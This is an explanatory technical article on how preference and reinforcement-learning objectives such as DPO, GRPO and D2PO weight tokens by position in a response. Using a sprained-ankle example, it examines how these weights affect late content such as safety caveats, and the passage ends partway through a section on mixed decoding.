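# How training objectives weight tokens by position, and what this does to the end of a response

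## How one score for a whole response trains every token

A large language model writes its answer in steps, adding a word or a piece of a word at each one. Developers improve the model mostly by using judgments of the finished answer, such as whether it is correct or better than another answer. Training has to turn each judgment into an adjustment of every step, which researchers call the credit assignment problem. A sequence-level objective, a training goal that scores or compares whole responses instead of single steps, determines how much each step counts. It may count all steps equally or count later ones less, either because its designers intended that or as a side effect of another design choice.

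"Late content" here means the material that usually comes near the end of a response: caveats about risks and exceptions, conclusions, corrections to what the model wrote earlier, and final answers that follow long reasoning.

Suppose a user asks what to do about a sprained ankle and receives an answer of 400 tokens (words or pieces of words). The first 370 cover rest, ice, bandaging and a dose of ibuprofen. The last 30 are a caveat that people who use blood thinners or have kidney disease should not take ibuprofen, and that anyone who cannot put weight on the ankle should see a doctor. The caveat is 7.5% of the response, but for some readers it matters most. How much the model learns about those 30 tokens from a score for all 400 depends on the training objective and on what the score measures.

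### Tokens and scores

Tokens do not line up neatly with words. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of "2024", which takes between one and four tokens depending on how a model's software splits text. At each step the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, based on the prompt $x$ and the response so far, and then draws one token from those probabilities. The probability of a whole response $y$ with $T$ tokens is the product of these next-token probabilities, so its logarithm is a sum with one term per token:

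$$\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the model, $\theta$ stands for its adjustable parameters, and $y_{<t}$ is everything in the response before position $t$. The methods described below raise this sum for some responses and lower it for others, using its gradient, the direction in which a small change in the parameters raises the sum fastest.

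One of the two main sources of these scores is human preference. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which describes OpenAI's InstructGPT, labelers ranked four to nine whole outputs for each prompt. Each ranking yields pairs of a preferred and a rejected response, with six pairs for four outputs and 36 for nine. A pair records which response the labeler preferred but not why, so if a labeler chose the ankle answer because of its caveat, the pair doesn't include that reason.

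Developers often use such pairs to train a reward model, which gives any response a score $r$. The usual recipe, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) sets it out, takes the probability that a person prefers response 1 to response 2 to be $\sigma(r_1 - r_2)$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The reward model is itself a language model with a small extra layer that converts its internal state at the last token into one number. (That state draws on the whole text, so reading the score there does not tie it to the last token.)

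The other source of the score is an automatic checker. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes checkers that compare a mathematical answer with the known solution, run a program against tests, or match a response against a required format. Whether the score comes from a checker or a reward model, it typically arrives once, when the response ends, which makes it a terminal reward.

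### The DPO loss as a sum over tokens

Direct preference optimization (DPO), the method that Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), learns from preference pairs without a separate reward model. It compares the model in training with a frozen reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually a copy of the starting point. For each token, take the log-probability ratio

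$$\ell_t = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

which is positive if training has made the token likelier and negative if it has made it less likely. With $c$ for the chosen response and $r$ for the rejected one, the loss for a pair is

$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\Big(\beta \sum_{t=1}^{T_c} \ell_t^{\,c} \;-\; \beta \sum_{t=1}^{T_r} \ell_t^{\,r}\Big)$$

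The constant $\beta$ controls how close the model must stay to the reference model. The 2023 paper wrote the loss with whole-response probabilities. *From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) derived the version that sums over tokens and showed that a model trained this way defines an implicit reward for each token.

In the gradient, each pair of chosen and rejected responses produces one coefficient, which is large when the model ranks the two the wrong way round. The update multiplies the gradient of every token's log-probability by this coefficient, regardless of the token's position, pushing log-probabilities up in the chosen response and down in the rejected one.

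A formula that weights every token equally can still train some tokens much more than others. If the chosen response is the full ankle answer and the rejected one is identical but stops after token 370, the first 370 log-ratios are the same on both sides and cancel exactly. The whole update then falls on the caveat and on the token that ends the rejected response. Two answers that the model generated separately usually diverge within the first sentence or so. Almost nothing cancels then, and the caveat shares the update with hundreds of tokens that may have had little to do with the labeler's choice.

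### The policy gradient, PPO and GRPO

Reinforcement learning works from responses that the model itself has just produced. The model generates a response, a reward model or checker scores it, and an update makes its tokens more or less likely. In its basic form the update follows the policy gradient:

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} A_t \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\Big]$$

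$J$ is the expected score, $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over sampled responses, and $A_t$ is the advantage, which measures how much better a token or response did than expected. Training makes a token more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

$A_t$ can be computed in two ways. The exact way compares the expected final score just after the token with the expected final score just before it, which requires a good estimate of how every half-finished response will turn out. The simpler way uses the score of the whole response for every token. *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (Han and Hu, 2026) sets out both forms, which have the same average. Subtracting a baseline from the score, such as the average score for that prompt, reduces noise, and it does not change this average as long as the baseline does not depend on the response being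 scored.

Proximal policy optimization (PPO) trains a second network, the value function, to predict the final score from a partial response, and uses its predictions to compute a separate advantage for each token. In this calculation, a later reward is multiplied by the discount factor γ, which is at most 1, once for each token of distance. The GAE parameter λ (from "generalized advantage estimation") controls how far back a later reward directly affects the advantages of earlier tokens. PPO also clips its updates, which removes the incentive to move a token's probability far from its old value in one round.

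Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) does without the value function. It samples several responses to one prompt and compares their scores. As *Not All Tokens Deserve Equal Credit* (2026) writes it out, response $i$ with score $R_i$ gets the advantage

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean of the group}}{\text{standard deviation of the group}}$$

A response's advantage is its score minus the mean score of the group of responses sampled for the same prompt, divided by the group's standard deviation (plus a tiny constant in the denominator). Every token in the response gets this same advantage in a clipped objective that averages over the response's $T_i$ tokens. Suppose the model writes four answers to a question about a hurt ankle, and they score 2, 1, 1 and 0. The mean is 1 and the standard deviation is about 0.71, so the best answer has an advantage of about 1.41. If that answer is 400 tokens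 long, the multiplier is about 1.41 for all 400, including the opening word, the ibuprofen dose and each token of the caveat.

Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu (2026), in *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization*, proved in general that GRPO gives every token in a response the same advantage when the reward is terminal and γ = 1. Every reward before the last is zero, so the sum of rewards from any position to the end is the final score. GRPO's baseline is one number for the whole group, so subtracting it gives the same result at every position. The theorem concerns only the advantage, so they set aside clipping and the penalty for drifting from the reference model. They argue that, as a result, irrelevant preamble and filler receive the same reinforcement as the one reasoning step that made a response succeed.

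The condition γ = 1 usually holds in practice. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues noted in 2024 that reinforcement learning from human feedback typically does not use a discount factor below 1. Yang and colleagues found in 2026 that nearly all training frameworks for language models set γ to 1 and that researchers rarely explore other values. Other applications use discounting to keep an endless sum of rewards finite, but a response has a finite length, so discounting isn't needed for this purpose.

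### Position weights

Both families of objectives can also weight each token by its position in the response. The position weight $w_t$ multiplies the contribution of token $t$, changing $\sum_t \ell_t$ to $\sum_t w_t \ell_t$ in DPO and $A_t$ to $w_t A_t$ in the policy gradient.

Plain DPO and GRPO with γ = 1 set $w_t = 1$ for every token. *Se-DPO* (Zhao, Wang and Wu, 2026) multiplies each token's term in the DPO loss by a credit factor. When all the factors are 1, this is the standard loss, which the paper calls "uniform summation". *Direction-Aware Token Credit Assignment with Reward-Model Gradients* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines weights for GRPO that average 1 within a response, whereas original GRPO weights every position equally, by $1/T$. In both papers the factors vary with what a token contributes, so they are token weights in a wider sense than strict position weights, which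 depend only on $t$.

With equal weights, the caveat in the ankle answer gets 30/400 of the total weight. Some preference losses add a decay factor that reduces this share, and a discounted reward introduces powers of γ. Dividing by response length, by contrast, rescales all 400 tokens by the same factor, so their weights stay equal to one another but count for more or less relative to those of tokens in another response.

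### Small weight and small effect

A token can learn little for either of two reasons: the objective gives it a small weight, or the choice of that token hardly changes the score. Hu and colleagues have a formula that keeps the two apart. To a first approximation, one update to a response with advantage $A$ changes the predicted reward by

$$\frac{\eta A}{T} \sum_{t} w_t \, d_t$$

where $\eta$ is the step size and $d_t$ measures how much the reward rises when the sampled token at position $t$ becomes more likely. The approximation treats positions as independent and takes $d_t$ from the gradients of a reward model, so it is a local estimate. But it shows that $w_t$ belongs to the objective, and $d_t$ to the score and the text. In a good response $d_t$ can even be negative for some tokens, and GRPO reinforces those too. When Hu and colleagues moved weight toward the tokens whose update promised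 the most reward, their models scored higher on average than GRPO-trained ones on all four of their evaluation metrics.

*Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?* (Young, 2026) derives an exact expression for how the gradient depends on position, apart from any weights on the tokens. Averaged over samples, the gradient at position $t$ equals the covariance between the expected final score once the token is in place and the gradient of the token's log-probability. If every plausible token at that position leads to much the same expected score, this covariance is close to zero. Young's score measures harm, but the derivation holds for any score of a finished response.

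As a simple example of this covariance, suppose that after token 370 the model either starts the caveat, with probability $p$, or stops. Let the expected score be 0.8 with the caveat and 0.5 without it. The gradient with respect to the log-odds of the caveat is then $p(1-p)(0.8-0.5)$. Its size varies even though every token has the same weight, $w_t = 1$. It is 0.075 at $p = 0.5$, and would be zero if the scorer gave the same score either way. At $p = 0.99$ it is only about 0.003, which does no harm because the model already writes the caveat almost every time. It is also about 0.003 at $p = 0.01$, where nearly every answer lacks the caveat and training will be slow to add it.

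A model is often nearly certain of the next token in a response. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* points out that once the first piece of a long word is written, the remaining pieces follow almost automatically. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) extends this idea to whole passages. It proves that late tokens that follow predictably from the preceding text contribute only small gradients under DPO and under plain imitation of example responses, even though neither objective gives those tokens less weight.

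Young's result is compatible with the complaint of Mishra and colleagues that GRPO reinforces filler as strongly as the decisive step, because the complaint applies to a single update and Young's result to the average over many. In each update, a filler phrase has a weight of 1, so in a successful response it gets the full multiplier. Over many updates, the same phrase appears in both successful and failed responses, so the pushes up and down cancel, leaving noise and an average effect close to zero.

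Late tokens need not be the ones with little effect. Hu and colleagues tie $d_t$ to the reward and not to the position, and 

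## Preference losses that shrink the weight of later tokens

In place of DPO's equal weights, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Earlier Tokens Contribute More*, proposed weights that shrink from each token to the next. Their method, D2PO, multiplies the log-ratio of token $t$ by $\gamma^t$, where γ is a number slightly below 1:

$$L_{\text{D2PO}} = -\log \sigma\Big(\beta \sum_{t=0}^{T_c} \gamma^t \ell_t^{\,c} \;-\; \beta \sum_{t=0}^{T_r} \gamma^t \ell_t^{\,r}\Big)$$

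With γ = 1 this is the ordinary DPO loss.

Two measurements led them to this design. They trained copies of three instruction-tuned models (Llama 3 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Mistral NeMo 12B) with DPO, then measured the KL divergence between each original and its copy at each position, which shows how far their next-token probabilities differ. The divergence was largest for early tokens and shrank along the response. They also found, on 1,000 samples, that models predict later tokens more confidently, with probabilities of up to about 0.9. They concluded that late tokens leave little room for improvement, while a better beginning gives the rest of the response a better foundation.

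Neither measurement shows what people prefer. The first shows where DPO changed a model, and late tokens may have changed little because training hardly reached them (a later section covers theories of why). The second is an average, so it hides a single uncertain choice among hundreds of easy ones, such as whether to start the caveat in the answer about the sprained ankle.

The derivation of the D2PO loss also assumes that labelers give less weight to later tokens. DPO compares the two responses' total rewards, whereas D2PO first discounts each token's reward by its position. At γ = 0.98, a labeler is assumed to give a reward at token 370 about 0.06% of the weight of an equal reward at the first token. If the real labeler chose the ankle answer because of its caveat, this assumption is badly wrong for that pair.

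### The caveat under exponential decay

At γ = 0.98, the value that Shao and colleagues recommend, a token's weight halves about every 34 tokens. In the 400-token ankle answer, the first 34 tokens hold half of the total weight and the first 100 hold 87%. The 30-token caveat holds about 0.026%, roughly 290 times less than the 7.5% it would hold under equal weights. Small changes in γ greatly alter this share, which is 0.64% at γ = 0.99 and a few billionths of the total weight at γ = 0.95.

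Decay also weakens the pair that trains the caveat most directly, in which the rejected response is the same answer cut off after token 370. The pair's whole update still falls on the caveat and on the token that ends the rejected response, but each of these tokens now has a weight below 0.0006. At the start of training, the pair's gradient on the caveat is less than 1/1,700 of its size under plain DPO, and other pairs in the batch, which differ from their first words, have far larger gradients.

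The models in these experiments had already been through instruction tuning, and a model that writes caveats before D2PO may well keep writing them afterwards, even if the loss gives them tiny weights. But the loss does little to preserve them, because the same factor also shrinks the comparison with the reference model. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention* that weighted DPO losses in general leave the model freer to depart from the reference on tokens with low weights. If changes to the opening of an answer also alter its ending, almost nothing in the D2PO loss limits that change.

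### Results against DPO

Shao and colleagues trained on UltraFeedback, a public collection of prompts with responses graded by GPT-4. In one setup they used the original response pairs. In the other, called on-policy, the model being trained generated five responses to each prompt, and a reward model picked the best and the worst. They tested the trained models on three chat benchmarks judged by GPT-4 Turbo: AlpacaEval 2 (805 questions), Arena-Hard (500 technical problems) and MT-Bench (80 questions). AlpacaEval 2 also has a length-controlled win rate, which corrects for the judge's bias toward long answers.

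With on-policy data and γ = 0.98, D2PO beat DPO on all three models, by 5.9 to 8.8 points in length-controlled win rate and by 3.3 to 9.7 points on Arena-Hard. MT-Bench scores hardly changed. With the original pairs, the gains were about 2 to 5 points in length-controlled win rate and 3 to 9 points on Arena-Hard. A γ of 0.98 gave every model its best length-controlled and Arena-Hard scores with on-policy data. The best value varied with the original pairs, though 0.95 did best on Arena-Hard for all three models.

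Four people also compared answers from the DPO and D2PO versions of Gemma, 200 pairs per benchmark, in random order. Counting a tie as half a win, D2PO won 67% on AlpacaEval 2 questions and 69% on Arena-Hard, according to the paper's table of wins, ties and losses (its text swaps the two figures). The evaluators considered accuracy, completeness and relevance. A missing caveat should count against completeness, but they gave one verdict per pair, so the results cannot show whether endings got better or worse.

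The mathematics scores are a closer test of late content, because a worked solution usually ends with its answer. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, the Llama model scored 78.5% before preference training, 70.5% after DPO and 72.0% after D2PO. On the harder MATH set it scored 7.9%, 7.8% and 8.5%. Gemma's scores were 87.4%, 88.5% and 88.9% on GSM8K, and 19.4%, 19.4% and 21.2% on MATH. So strong decay damaged final answers no more than DPO did, and perhaps a little less. However, the training data were general instructions, and the models could already do this mathematics. The scores therefore show that an existing skill survived training that gave its final tokens almost no weight, but not that a model could learn to get final answers right from such a loss.

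### How much of the gain comes from a smaller β

Decay shifts weight toward early tokens, and it also reduces the total. At γ = 0.98, the weights of a 400-token response add up to about 50, compared with 400 in DPO. Shrinking the sum by a factor of eight has much the same effect as lowering β from 0.1 to 0.0125, and a smaller β lets the model move further from the reference before the loss levels off. The default version of D2PO shrinks the sum again because it counts $t$ from the start of the prompt, so a 100-token prompt multiplies every weight in the response by another 0.13. This leaves the caveat's share unchanged, but longer prompts reduce the sum more. Shao and colleagues found that counting from the start of the response also beat DPO but did clearly worse than their default, and they concluded that the scaling factor is very important.

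The D2PO paper's main comparison keeps β at 0.1 for both DPO and D2PO. Its appendix also reports results for DPO at β = 0.01, where most of D2PO's advantage disappears. On Arena-Hard, this DPO scores 65.2 to D2PO's 66.4 with Gemma and 45.2 to 47.3 with Llama, and it leads 63.6 to 62.3 with Mistral NeMo. D2PO still leads in length-controlled win rate by 2.7 to 4.8 points on these models. On a larger, 27-billion-parameter Gemma, D2PO leads by 1.5 points in length-controlled win rate and 1.2 on Arena-Hard.

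The same problem affects the experiment with γ above 1, which was meant to test whether emphasizing late tokens is harmful. With on-policy training at γ = 1.01, Llama had a length-controlled win rate of 38.3% and an Arena-Hard score of 28.1, far below DPO at β = 0.1 (47.6% and 42.4). At γ = 1.02, training collapsed on the other two models. Shao and colleagues take this as evidence that overemphasizing later tokens degrades a model. But at γ = 1.01 the 400th token has a weight of about 53, even without counting the prompt. Such large weights act like a much larger β, which holds a model near its starting point, and Llama's starting scores were 40.1% and 27.6. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of emphasizing late tokens from the effect of using large weights. Weights that rise along the response but average 1 would have made a fairer test.

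### Other shapes of decay

Shao and colleagues compared exponential decay with three alternatives on Gemma. Head decay gives full weight to the first $\gamma T$ tokens of a response and none to the rest. Linear decay lowers the weight steadily to zero at token $\gamma T$. Power-law decay gives token $t$ a weight of $1/t^\gamma$, which drops steeply at first and then flattens out. The totals and shares below are calculated with $\gamma = 0.98$ in every formula, counting tokens from the start of the 400-token ankle answer. The scores were measured.

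| Weights | Total weight | Caveat's share | Length-controlled win rate (%) | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal (DPO, β = 0.1) | 400 | 7.5% | 53.4 | 56.7 |
| Head | 393 | 5.9% | 54.7 | 57.4 |
| Linear | 197 | 0.33% | 54.5 | 59.4 |
| Exponential | 50 | 0.026% | 59.7 | 66.4 |
| Power-law | 7 | 1.3% | 57.7 | 71.2 |
| Equal (DPO, β = 0.01) | 40 (after rescaling to β = 0.1) | 7.5% | 57.1 | 65.2 |

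The paper's text describes head and linear decay as worse than vanilla DPO, which is true when DPO uses β = 0.01. Against DPO at β = 0.1, the version in the main comparison, both score slightly higher on AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, and the only lower score is head decay's on MT-Bench (8.2 against 8.3).

Power-law decay did best on Arena-Hard, although it gives the caveat about 50 times the share that exponential decay does. It also produced the longest answers, which is partly why Shao and colleagues preferred exponential decay. Across the six rows, the Arena-Hard score rises as the total weight falls, with one near-tie between exponential decay and DPO at β = 0.01, but it doesn't track the caveat's share. These are only six results on one model, but they suggest that much of the apparent benefit of ignoring late tokens comes from a smaller β.

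### The theoretical argument for an optimal γ

Shao and colleagues also offer a theorem. It limits how far a trained model can fall short of the optimal one when every token's reward counts fully, and it assumes that no token's reward exceeds $R$ in size. Write $H$ for the length of the response and $S = (1-\gamma^H)/(1-\gamma)$ for the total weight. The shortfall is then at most

$$2(H - S)R \;+\; 2S^2 D R$$

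where $D$ is the average total variation distance between the two models' next-token probabilities, which runs from 0 (identical) to 1. The first term is the price of ignoring later rewards, and it grows as γ falls. The second term shrinks as γ falls. The authors infer that some γ between 0 and 1 must strike the best balance.

This is less persuasive when we plug in numbers. For $H = 400$ and γ = 0.98, $S$ is about 50 and the first term alone is about $700R$. Each response's total reward must lie between $-400R$ and $400R$, so no model can fall short by more than $800R$. Once $D$ exceeds about 0.02, the bound is above $800R$ and adds no information.

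If $D$ is held fixed, the bound is smallest at $S = 1/(2D)$, where it equals $(2H - S)R$. At 400 tokens, γ = 0.98 is the best choice only if $D$ = 0.01, and the bound is then $750R$ out of a possible $800R$. So when strong decay minimizes the bound on a long answer, the bound guarantees almost nothing. If $D$ is below 1/800 at this length, the bound is smallest with no decay, so having two terms that move in opposite directions does not ensure that the best γ is below 1. The bound can be more informative for short answers, but decay removes the least from those.

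### Reducing weight only where one response is longer

D2PO was partly meant to curb verbosity, the tendency of DPO-trained models to write longer and longer answers. Two methods from 2024 addressed the same problem but reduced the weight of tokens at the end of a response much less than D2PO did.

*Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Bai and colleagues, 2024) introduces LD-DPO, which gives tokens a weight of 1 up to the length of the shorter response in a pair and gives the extra tokens in the longer response a weight α between 0 and 1. LD-DPO is the same as ordinary DPO at α = 1 and ignores the extra tokens at α = 0.

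Under LD-DPO, the weight of the ankle answer's caveat depends on the length of the rejected response. If the rejected response has 500 tokens, the caveat keeps its full weight. If it has 370, the caveat is exactly the part of the answer beyond that length, and at α = 0.5 its share of the answer's weight falls from 7.5% to 3.9%, which is still about 150 times its share under D2PO. An answer with a caveat is usually longer than the same answer without one, so LD-DPO unfortunately tends to reduce the caveat's weight in the very pairs where the caveat distinguishes the two responses.

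The best α was 0.3 for the chat version of Llama 2 13B, 0.5 for Llama 3 8B Instruct and 0.6 for Qwen2 7B Instruct, and a little lower for versions without the developers' own instruction tuning. Across six models, answers were roughly 8% to 38% shorter than with DPO. On Llama 3 8B Instruct, the average AlpacaEval 2 answer shrank from 393 tokens to 308, while the length-controlled win rate rose from 40.2% to 44.0%. Lowering α to 0.5 produced most of the shortening. Going lower shortened answers only slightly more and made scores worse, which Liu and colleagues attribute to losing real preferences expressed in the extra text. This is evidence that the part of a longer response beyond the shorter one's length contains something worth learning, and that losing it can lower scores on chat benchmarks.

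Their explanation of why DPO favors length is weaker than their experiments. They show that the loss's derivative with respect to a response's probability is inversely proportional to that probability, which is tiny for long responses. But training adjusts the model's parameters, and a parameter's effect on a response's probability is proportional to that probability. The two factors cancel, leaving one coefficient per pair of responses in DPO's gradient. Length matters because a longer response adds more terms to the sum over tokens.

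Lu, Li and colleagues (2024) gave this explanation in *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence* and tested it by training Tulu 2, a 13-billion-parameter model, on two sets of about 27,000 UltraFeedback pairs. The preferred response was always longer in the first set and always shorter in the second. After DPO, the model's average score on five benchmarks was 51.0 with the first set and 40.6 with the second. With their own method, SamPO, it reached 49.7 on the second set.

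SamPO draws tokens uniformly at random from the longer response, as many as the shorter one contains, and only those tokens enter the loss from the longer response. The formula in Lu and colleagues' paper favors no position, and *BA-DPO* (2026), which uses SamPO as a baseline, also describes it as down-sampling. Shao and colleagues describe it as limiting the computation to the shorter response's range, which sounds as if it cut off the end. Against a rejected response of 200 tokens, each token of the ankle answer has a 50% chance of being drawn. On average, 15 of the caveat's 30 tokens enter the loss, and its expected share stays at 7.5%.

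SamPO still made answers shorter, so a developer can curb verbosity without taking weight away from endings. On Llama 3 8B Instruct, the average length fell from 422 tokens with DPO to 375, and the length-controlled win rate rose from 23.2% to 32.0%. Lu and colleagues had 30 annotators grade a 72-billion-parameter model's answers as acceptable or incorrect. The acceptable share rose from 72.0% with DPO to 78.2% with SamPO. On logical reasoning, where the conclusion normally comes last, it rose from 73.3% to 83.6%. LD-DPO did better than SamPO on AlpacaEval 2 in all six of Liu and colleagues' comparisons, with shorter answers each time, so a penalty on the excess part may bring a further benefit.

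### From position to content

Position plays a smaller part in more recent losses. Yang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Token-Importance Guided Direct Preference Optimization*, combine two weights for each token. The first is an estimate of how strongly the token influences the model's prediction at the end of the response. The second comes from a fixed bell curve centered on the middle of the response, which gives the first and last tokens about 14% of the peak weight. On its own, the curve would give the ankle caveat about 2.3% of the total weight. They use the curve because models already attend too much to beginnings and endings and too little to the middle. This is hard to reconcile with D2PO, which gives the first token the highest weight.

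Huang and colleagues reject D2PO's decay as a rigid heuristic and weight tokens by content instead. They show a model both responses, ask it which is better, and weight each token by the attention it receives when the model gives its verdict. The first token received 8% of the total attention in Llama 3 8B Instruct, but the researchers found that initial tokens were mostly stock opening phrases, so they reset the first token's weight to the average. Among tokens that occurred at least 100 times, "(Note", a common way to open a caveat, had the highest average weight, at about 0.127, compared with about 0.003 for an average token in a response of typical length. The ranking ignores position, so it is only a hint, but it suggests that some caveats are highly informative to a model judging answers.

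On Llama 3 8B Instruct, this method had a length-controlled win rate of 60.8%, compared with 49.0% for DPO, though DPO scored slightly higher on Arena-Hard (54.0 to 52.1). Huang and colleagues also tested the bell-curve method, but not D2PO. The bell-curve method's length-controlled win rate was only 35.4%, but its settings, unlike DPO's, did not come from an earlier search for the best values.

Two other losses also don't use position to set token weights. *GAW-PO* (2026) lowers the weights of tokens in the rejected response when penalizing them would probably interfere with preferred behavior. To deal with noisy preference labels, *PORT* (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compares how the chosen and rejected tokens rank in probability within a batch and lowers the weight where the rejected token ranks unusually high.

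### Verbosity, noise and missing endings

The best argument for exponential decay is that it caps the influence of length. At γ = 0.98, a response's weights add up to less than 50, however long it is. An 800-token response therefore has almost the same total weight as a 400-token one, whereas DPO gives it twice as much. Shao and colleagues found that DPO's loss was larger on pairs with a longer preferred response than on pairs with a shorter one, and that D2PO narrowed the gap.

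The effect on the length of actual answers is less consistent. Compared with DPO at β = 0.1, D2PO with on-policy data gave AlpacaEval 2 answers that were 13% shorter for Llama and 11% shorter for Mistral NeMo, but 12% longer for Gemma. With the original UltraFeedback pairs and the stronger decay of γ = 0.95, D2PO's answers were 11% to 25% longer on all three models. D2PO looks better next to DPO at β = 0.01. With on-policy data, its answers were shorter or about as long, and its length-controlled win rates were somewhat higher.

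The other argument for giving late tokens less weight is noise. Many late differences between two responses had nothing to do with the labeler's choice, and lower weights reduce their effect on the update. But lower weights also reduce the effect of late differences that did decide the label, because position alone doesn't show which differences mattered. In Zhu and colleagues' analysis of noisy labels, the ideal weight instead falls as a pair's risk of a wrong label rises and as the token's gradient grows. Late tokens that a model already predicts with confidence tend to have small gradients, so by this reasoning they could safely keep more of their weight.

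The benchmarks probably wouldn't detect a lost ending, because their judges compare whole answers and give no separate mark for a caveat or a conclusion. Lu and colleagues trained a small model on a set of conversations about helpfulness and harmlessness. SimPO, one of the rival methods, produced answers that averaged under 15 tokens and often left out necessary content. In one case, the preferred response offered to send some links, while SimPO's answer was just "Sure!" GPT-4 still preferred SimPO's answers to those of the starting model 78.9% of the time, compared with 74.5% for DPO. On a summarization task, SimPO won only 33.3% of comparisons.

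Length control does not fully solve the problem either. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) describes a model whose length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 ranged from 23% to 29% when only the instructed answer length changed. That range is wider than D2PO's lead over DPO at β = 0.01. None of the experiments with D2PO, LD-DPO or SamPO measured how often a model included a caveat the question called for, so a method could make a model omit some of these caveats and still score higher.

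## Preference training on only the first part of a response

D2PO gradually reduces the weight of later tokens. A cruder method is to truncate responses before training, which ignores the later tokens entirely. The head decay that Shao and colleagues tried had the same effect, but only on the last 2% of each response. In *Shallow Preference Signals*, Qi, Qiu and colleagues (2025) kept only the first 50%, 40%, 33% or 25% of both responses in each preference pair, left the label unchanged, and trained reward models and DPO models on the truncated pairs. They hypothesized that the early tokens already show which response is better and that the rest adds little except noise.

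All four cuts remove the caveat from the 400-token ankle answer, because the caveat begins at token 371. They also change what a model learns from the pair in which the rejected response is the same answer without the caveat. Halving both responses leaves 200 tokens of the chosen one and 185 of the rejected one. The shared 185 tokens cancel as before, so the whole update now comes from tokens 186 to 200 of the chosen response. Those tokens might be a sentence about bandaging that both original responses contained.

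### Reward models that never saw an ending

Qi and colleagues trained their reward models from gemma-2b-it, a small Google chat model, on three public preference datasets: Skywork, UltraFeedback and RLHFlow. They later added SHP, a dataset of human-written responses. They tested the models on RewardBench, a collection of response pairs in which one response is known to be better. The score is the percentage of pairs in which the reward model ranks the better response higher, so guessing would give 50%.

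| Training data | Full responses | First 50% | First 40% | First 33% | First 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork | 75.85 | 75.88 | 76.35 | 70.00 | 69.92 |
| UltraFeedback | 73.91 | 73.27 | 71.94 | 70.18 | 63.55 |
| RLHFlow | 65.96 | 72.16 | 69.71 | 62.44 | 55.62 |
| SHP | 70.08 | 70.56 | 69.89 | 68.82 | 67.12 |

Halving the responses never lowered the overall score by more than 0.7 points, and with RLHFlow data it raised the score by 6.2. Some changes within RewardBench's four categories were much larger. With Skywork responses cut to half their length, accuracy on ordinary chat fell from 80.7% to 73.2%, while accuracy on reasoning rose from 70.4% to 77.7%. When they were cut to a third, chat accuracy was only 58.7%. The RLHFlow gain came almost entirely from reasoning, where accuracy rose from 59.8% to 83.7%. With UltraFeedback, halving the responses slightly helped chat and slightly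 hurt reasoning.

A 24-point jump is hard to explain by openings containing most of the signal, because the full responses contain the same openings. Either something in the second halves made the reward model worse, or the run on full responses went badly. Repeating the runs could distinguish these explanations, but Qi and colleagues report one score per setting, with no error bars or significance tests.

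Small differences between the totals also depend on how the four categories are combined. The totals are not plain averages, which would reverse the table's order of full and cut responses for both datasets. With plain averages, full Skywork responses are slightly ahead (75.9%, against 75.7% at half and 75.2% at 40%), and cut UltraFeedback responses are ahead (72.6% at half and 72.4% at 40%, against 71.1% in full).

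More severe cuts make reward models less accurate. Qi and colleagues trained separate reward models for helpfulness, honesty, instruction following and truthfulness, and tested them on UltraFeedback's test data. Average accuracy was 88% with full or half-length training responses, 79.5% when they kept the first 20% of each response, and 70.5% when they kept the first 10%.

### DPO on cut responses

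The DPO experiment used Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and the Skywork pairs, with GPT-4o judging the answers to AlpacaEval 2 questions.

| Win rate (%) | Before DPO | Full responses | First 50% | First 40% | First 33% | First 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length-controlled | 21.45 | 24.90 | 25.19 | 24.85 | 23.51 | 21.13 |
| Raw | 22.37 | 23.92 | 24.15 | 23.57 | 23.43 | 20.96 |

DPO on full responses raised the length-controlled win rate by about 3.5 points and the raw win rate by 1.6. If truncation removed a third of that benefit, the length-controlled win rate would fall by only about one point. With 805 questions, a win rate near 25% has a standard error of roughly 1.5 points, if each verdict counts as a simple win or loss. Comparing models on the same questions reduces the uncertainty somewhat, but the 0.3-point lead from training on half-length responses is still too small to mean much.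 The clearest result is that the benefit of DPO disappears when training uses only the first 25% of each response.

### Human-written responses

Language models wrote most of the responses in the first three datasets. Qi and colleagues suspected that early concentration might come from generating text token by token. They checked this with the SHP dataset, in which people wrote the responses and provided the preference labels.

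The reward models trained on SHP lost only three points when the responses were cut to their first quarter, so openings are useful in human-written text too. However, SHP is a weak test for reasoning. The model trained on full responses got only 56.2% of the reasoning pairs right, and guessing would get 50%, so cutting the responses could not lower accuracy much.

### A tuned opening with an untuned ending

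In another experiment, Qi and colleagues changed decoding rather than training. They took a version of Llama 3 8B that others had trained with DPO, along with the checkpoint from just before that training. The tuned model generated the first $t$ tokens of a response and the earlier checkpoint generated the rest. In a variant, the tuned model generated a token only where the KL divergence between the two models exceeded a threshold.

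The baseline blended the two models at every position:

$$\pi_{\text{mix}} \propto \pi_{\text{ref}} \left(\frac{\pi_{\text{DPO}}}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\right)^{a}$$

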